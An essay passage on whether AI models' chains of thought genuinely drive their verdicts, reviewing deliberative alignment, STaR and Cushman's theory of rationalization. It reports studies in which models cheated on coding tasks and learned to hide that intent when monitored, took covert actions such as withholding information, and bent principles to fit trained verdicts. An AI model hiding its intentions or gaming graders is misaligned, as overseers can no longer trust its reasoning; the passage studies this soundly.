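The researchers first gave a reasoning model without safety training a request and the relevant part of the policy, so that its chain of thought would cite the policy. Another model with access to the policy scored the results, and the researchers kept the good ones. They then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the resulting examples, so it learned to recall the policy from memory. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy scored the final answers. The researchers hid the chain of thought from this judge because they worried that scoring the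 reasoning directly would encourage deceptive chains of thought.

The trained models were harder to trick into giving harmful answers and also refused fewer harmless requests. This shows that the method improved the verdicts, but recalling the policy may not have been the reason. When the policy was in the prompt, it could easily have caused the verdict. A model trained on the resulting text learns to produce both the policy citation and the verdict, but its verdict may not depend on the citation. The model could decline the daughter's request because the request resembles others it learned to decline, and cite a rule about other people's accounts because such a rule usually appears at that point in the text.

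An experimenter could tell the difference by changing the policy that the chain of thought cites. If the edited chain of thought "recalls" a rule that heirs may have access and the model then helps her, the recalled policy has some influence on the verdict. Ri and colleagues also found that training on chains of thought from other sources made refusals harder to predict at the first reasoning token, which gives some reason to think that taught reasoning can postpone a decision.

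Grading the reasoning itself is riskier. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and its chain of thought often revealed this. When they penalized chains of thought that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to keep cheating without revealing the intention. A chain of thought under this kind of pressure comes closest to fitting the purpose claim. In the email example, a judge that grades the reasoning might score response B above response A only because B never wavers.

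In 2025, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI extended deliberative alignment beyond harmful requests. They used it to train o3 and o4-mini against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. In their tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But according to Højmark and colleagues, the training carried over to new situations much less well when the model had been more aware of its graders during training. A model can write about principles to apply them or to satisfy the grader, and both may earn the same reward during training.

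OpenAI has also used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations that test beneficial traits under pressure, including honesty, openness to correction and "metacognitive transparency", the ability to explain one's thinking process. A judge can tell whether such an explanation is clear and plausible, but usually can't tell whether it is true. Rewarding good explanations without an independent check could therefore favor confabulation. It might be safer to reward an explanation only when it correctly predicts how the model's verdict changes when the facts change.

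### A trained verdict and contrary principles

Motivated reasoning can emerge even when nobody grades the reasoning. The model that defended a racist essay as a way to combat racism came from an experiment by Howe and Carroll, who first trained Llama 3 8B to reason before answering. In one setting, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In each of four others, they rewarded a different recommendation: the safe option, the risky option, an immediate payoff, or a larger payoff later.

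Howe and Carroll had the model write 16 responses to each prompt, then trained it on the highest-scoring one, labeled good, and the lowest-scoring one, labeled bad. They repeated this process ten times. Like the group-relative method, this one treats each response as a unit and doesn't separate deliberation from excuses. Howe and Carroll required the reasoning to follow the right format but put no direct pressure on its content.

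As training progressed, the model followed principles in the prompt less and less when they conflicted with the behavior being trained, and its reasoning increasingly distorted them to fit that behavior. In one chain of thought, it recommended an immediate payoff although the principles favored long-term value, and it played down the later reward by saying that the user "may not even need it in a year".

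The effect appeared in both directions. A model that had learned to recommend safe options twisted principles that favored risk, and a model that had learned to recommend risky options twisted principles that favored safety. So the effect can't be due to one side being easier to defend.

The principles were not in the training prompts, so training had never rewarded the model for misreading them. Training had changed which verdict the model tended to give, and the new prompt then required it to reason about principles that supported the opposite verdict. Most human text that cites a principle and then reaches a verdict presents the two as compatible. A model that has learned this pattern, and whose verdict is hard to change, will tend to reinterpret the principle to fit the verdict. This may explain why a model with no friends or self-image to protect would argue for its first leaning, a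 question Haidt's theory left open. On this account, a strong leaning and a habit of writing reasons that match verdicts are enough.

The evidence has weaknesses. Except for harmful requests, the main test prompt instructed the model to say what it thought the right answer was before working through the principles, which encourages reasoning after the fact. When the researchers told it only to follow the principles, it complied more, and motivated reasoning usually still rose, though less smoothly. Each experiment was a single run on about 60 test prompts.

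The measure of motivated reasoning may also overlap with disobedience. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). Its ratings were within one point of a human rating in 46 of 50 cases, so they seem reasonably reliable. But a model that disobeys its principles almost has to reject or bend them in its reasoning. It would be useful to know how often the model openly disagreed with the principles and how Gemini rated those cases, because open disagreement would show a fixed verdict without the dishonest-looking argument.

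### Habits that models bring to reinforcement learning

If the reward doesn't depend on the style of reasoning, a model's final style may depend mostly on the style it started with. The research group Geodesic uses a toy model of training to illustrate these "rich-get-richer dynamics." Suppose 60 percent of a model's responses argue for one side, 10 percent weigh both sides, and 30 percent ramble. The one-sided and balanced responses always earn the reward, and the rambling ones never do. In the simplest kind of training, each style has one adjustable number that sets its probability. The number for one-sided responses would rise six times as fast as the number for balanced ones, because the model tries the one-sided style six times as often. Balanced reasoning would become less common relative to one-sided reasoning, even though both always earn the reward.

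Pretraining is an obvious source of one-sided reasoning. Much human writing about moral questions defends a position the writer already holds, and editorials and court briefs seldom show how the writer came to hold it. A model that imitates such text can argue for one side before it has reached a verdict. The style of its reasoning would then wrongly suggest that the verdict came first. Examples of people thinking aloud would teach a model to sound undecided, possibly even when it has already reached a verdict.

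Distillation can also separate reasons from verdicts. DeepSeek trained its distilled models without any reinforcement learning, on about 800,000 examples, most of which included chains of thought. When the larger model wrote "I can't check that she is who she says she is", the sentence may have changed its verdict. The smaller model only has to learn that such a sentence often comes next and that a refusal often follows. It may learn to use the sentence as the larger model did, or it may learn to predict the refusal from the request alone, so that the sentence has no effect on the verdict.

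One early method, *STaR* (2022), deliberately trained a model on rationalizations. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write reasons and an answer for each training question. If the answer was right, they kept the reasons. If it was wrong, they gave the model the right answer as a hint and had it write reasons leading there, a step they called rationalization. They then deleted the hint, trained the original model on all the reasons that led to right answers, and repeated the process with the improved model. Some of the training text therefore presented reasons as leading to an answer that the model had been given before it wrote them.

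This made it better at finding answers. On multiple-choice questions that require common sense, the model scored 72.5 percent with the rationalization step and 68.8 percent without it. Training on the answers alone gave 60 percent. On grade-school mathematics, rationalization made little difference, with scores of 10.7 percent with it and 10.1 percent without it. Rationalization helps partly because it lets the model practice on questions it would otherwise keep failing, but the comparison with answers alone suggests that training on reasons also helped.

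The human theories don't obviously account for this result. The researchers had supplied the answer, so the reasons the model invented to support it could not have produced it. After training, similar reasons could help produce answers to new questions. The same text can therefore be a rationalization when a model first writes it and part of real problem-solving later.

### Whether rationalizing can be rational

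The psychologist Fiery Cushman makes a similar argument about people in *Rationalization is rational* (2020). On his account, someone who rationalizes acts for no considered reason, then invents the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible and adopts them as her own. Although those beliefs and desires didn't cause the act, Cushman calls this a useful fiction, because instincts, habits and social norms often contain information that the person has never put into words.

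Suppose a woman from a fishing village never goes out to sea when the wind is from the east, just because nobody there does. When a visitor asks why, she says that east winds bring storms. She has made up this reason on the spot, but the custom may well exist because of storms. She can now use this belief in situations the custom doesn't cover, such as planning a walk in the hills. Cushman calls this transfer of information between systems in the mind "representational exchange".

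The benefit depends on whether the habit was good. Cushman can say that habits often reflect experience, as Railton says of learned intuitions. But if the village avoided east winds because of a superstition, the woman's invented belief would extend the mistake to the hills.

Some of Cushman's critics think he has picked an unusually favorable kind of rationalization. In a commentary, Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel deny that rationalization typically means inventing reasons for a past act, and argue that his account hides how harmful it can be. The man who talks himself into keeping a wallet does so before he acts, and he isn't extracting wisdom from a habit. Jake Quilty-Dunn argues in another commentary that rationalization mostly protects people's view of themselves as competent and moral. He says this may help keep them motivated but is still irrational.

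Quilty-Dunn's objection applies less clearly to models, since nobody has shown that they have a self-image to protect. Ellis and Schwitzgebel's objection applies directly, because a reasoning model writes its reasons before it acts. When the model in Howe and Carroll's experiment defended a racist essay, it leaned toward compliance because it had been rewarded for complying with harmful requests. That leaning gave it no useful information, and its reasons only made a bad verdict look principled.

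Cushman's idea applies better across several rounds of training than within one response. A person can remember a reason she invented yesterday, but a model usually loses its chain of thought when the conversation ends, unless a developer trains the model on it. Reinforcement learning does so whenever a response has a positive advantage. If the model declines the daughter's request out of habit in response B and then writes that nobody can confirm who she is, the reward for that response makes the sentence more likely in similar cases. In a later response, the model might consider what was originally an excuse early enough for it to affect the verdict, and might then help someone who can prove her identity.

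An invented reason could also remain an excuse that the model writes more often. Researchers could test this by training a model on requests for access to other people's accounts and rewarding only its verdicts. The rewards would follow an unstated rule that the owner must have agreed. One copy of the model would then write reasons after each verdict and train on them, while another would train on equally long text about something else. Both would then judge a different kind of request, such as one to see a relative's medical records. If Cushman's account applies to models, the copy trained on invented reasons should be better at taking the owner's consent into account in the new cases. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with a careless judge who rewards helping anyone who sounds upset. Inventing reasons should then make the model worse, because it would come to treat helping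 anyone who sounds upset as a principle.
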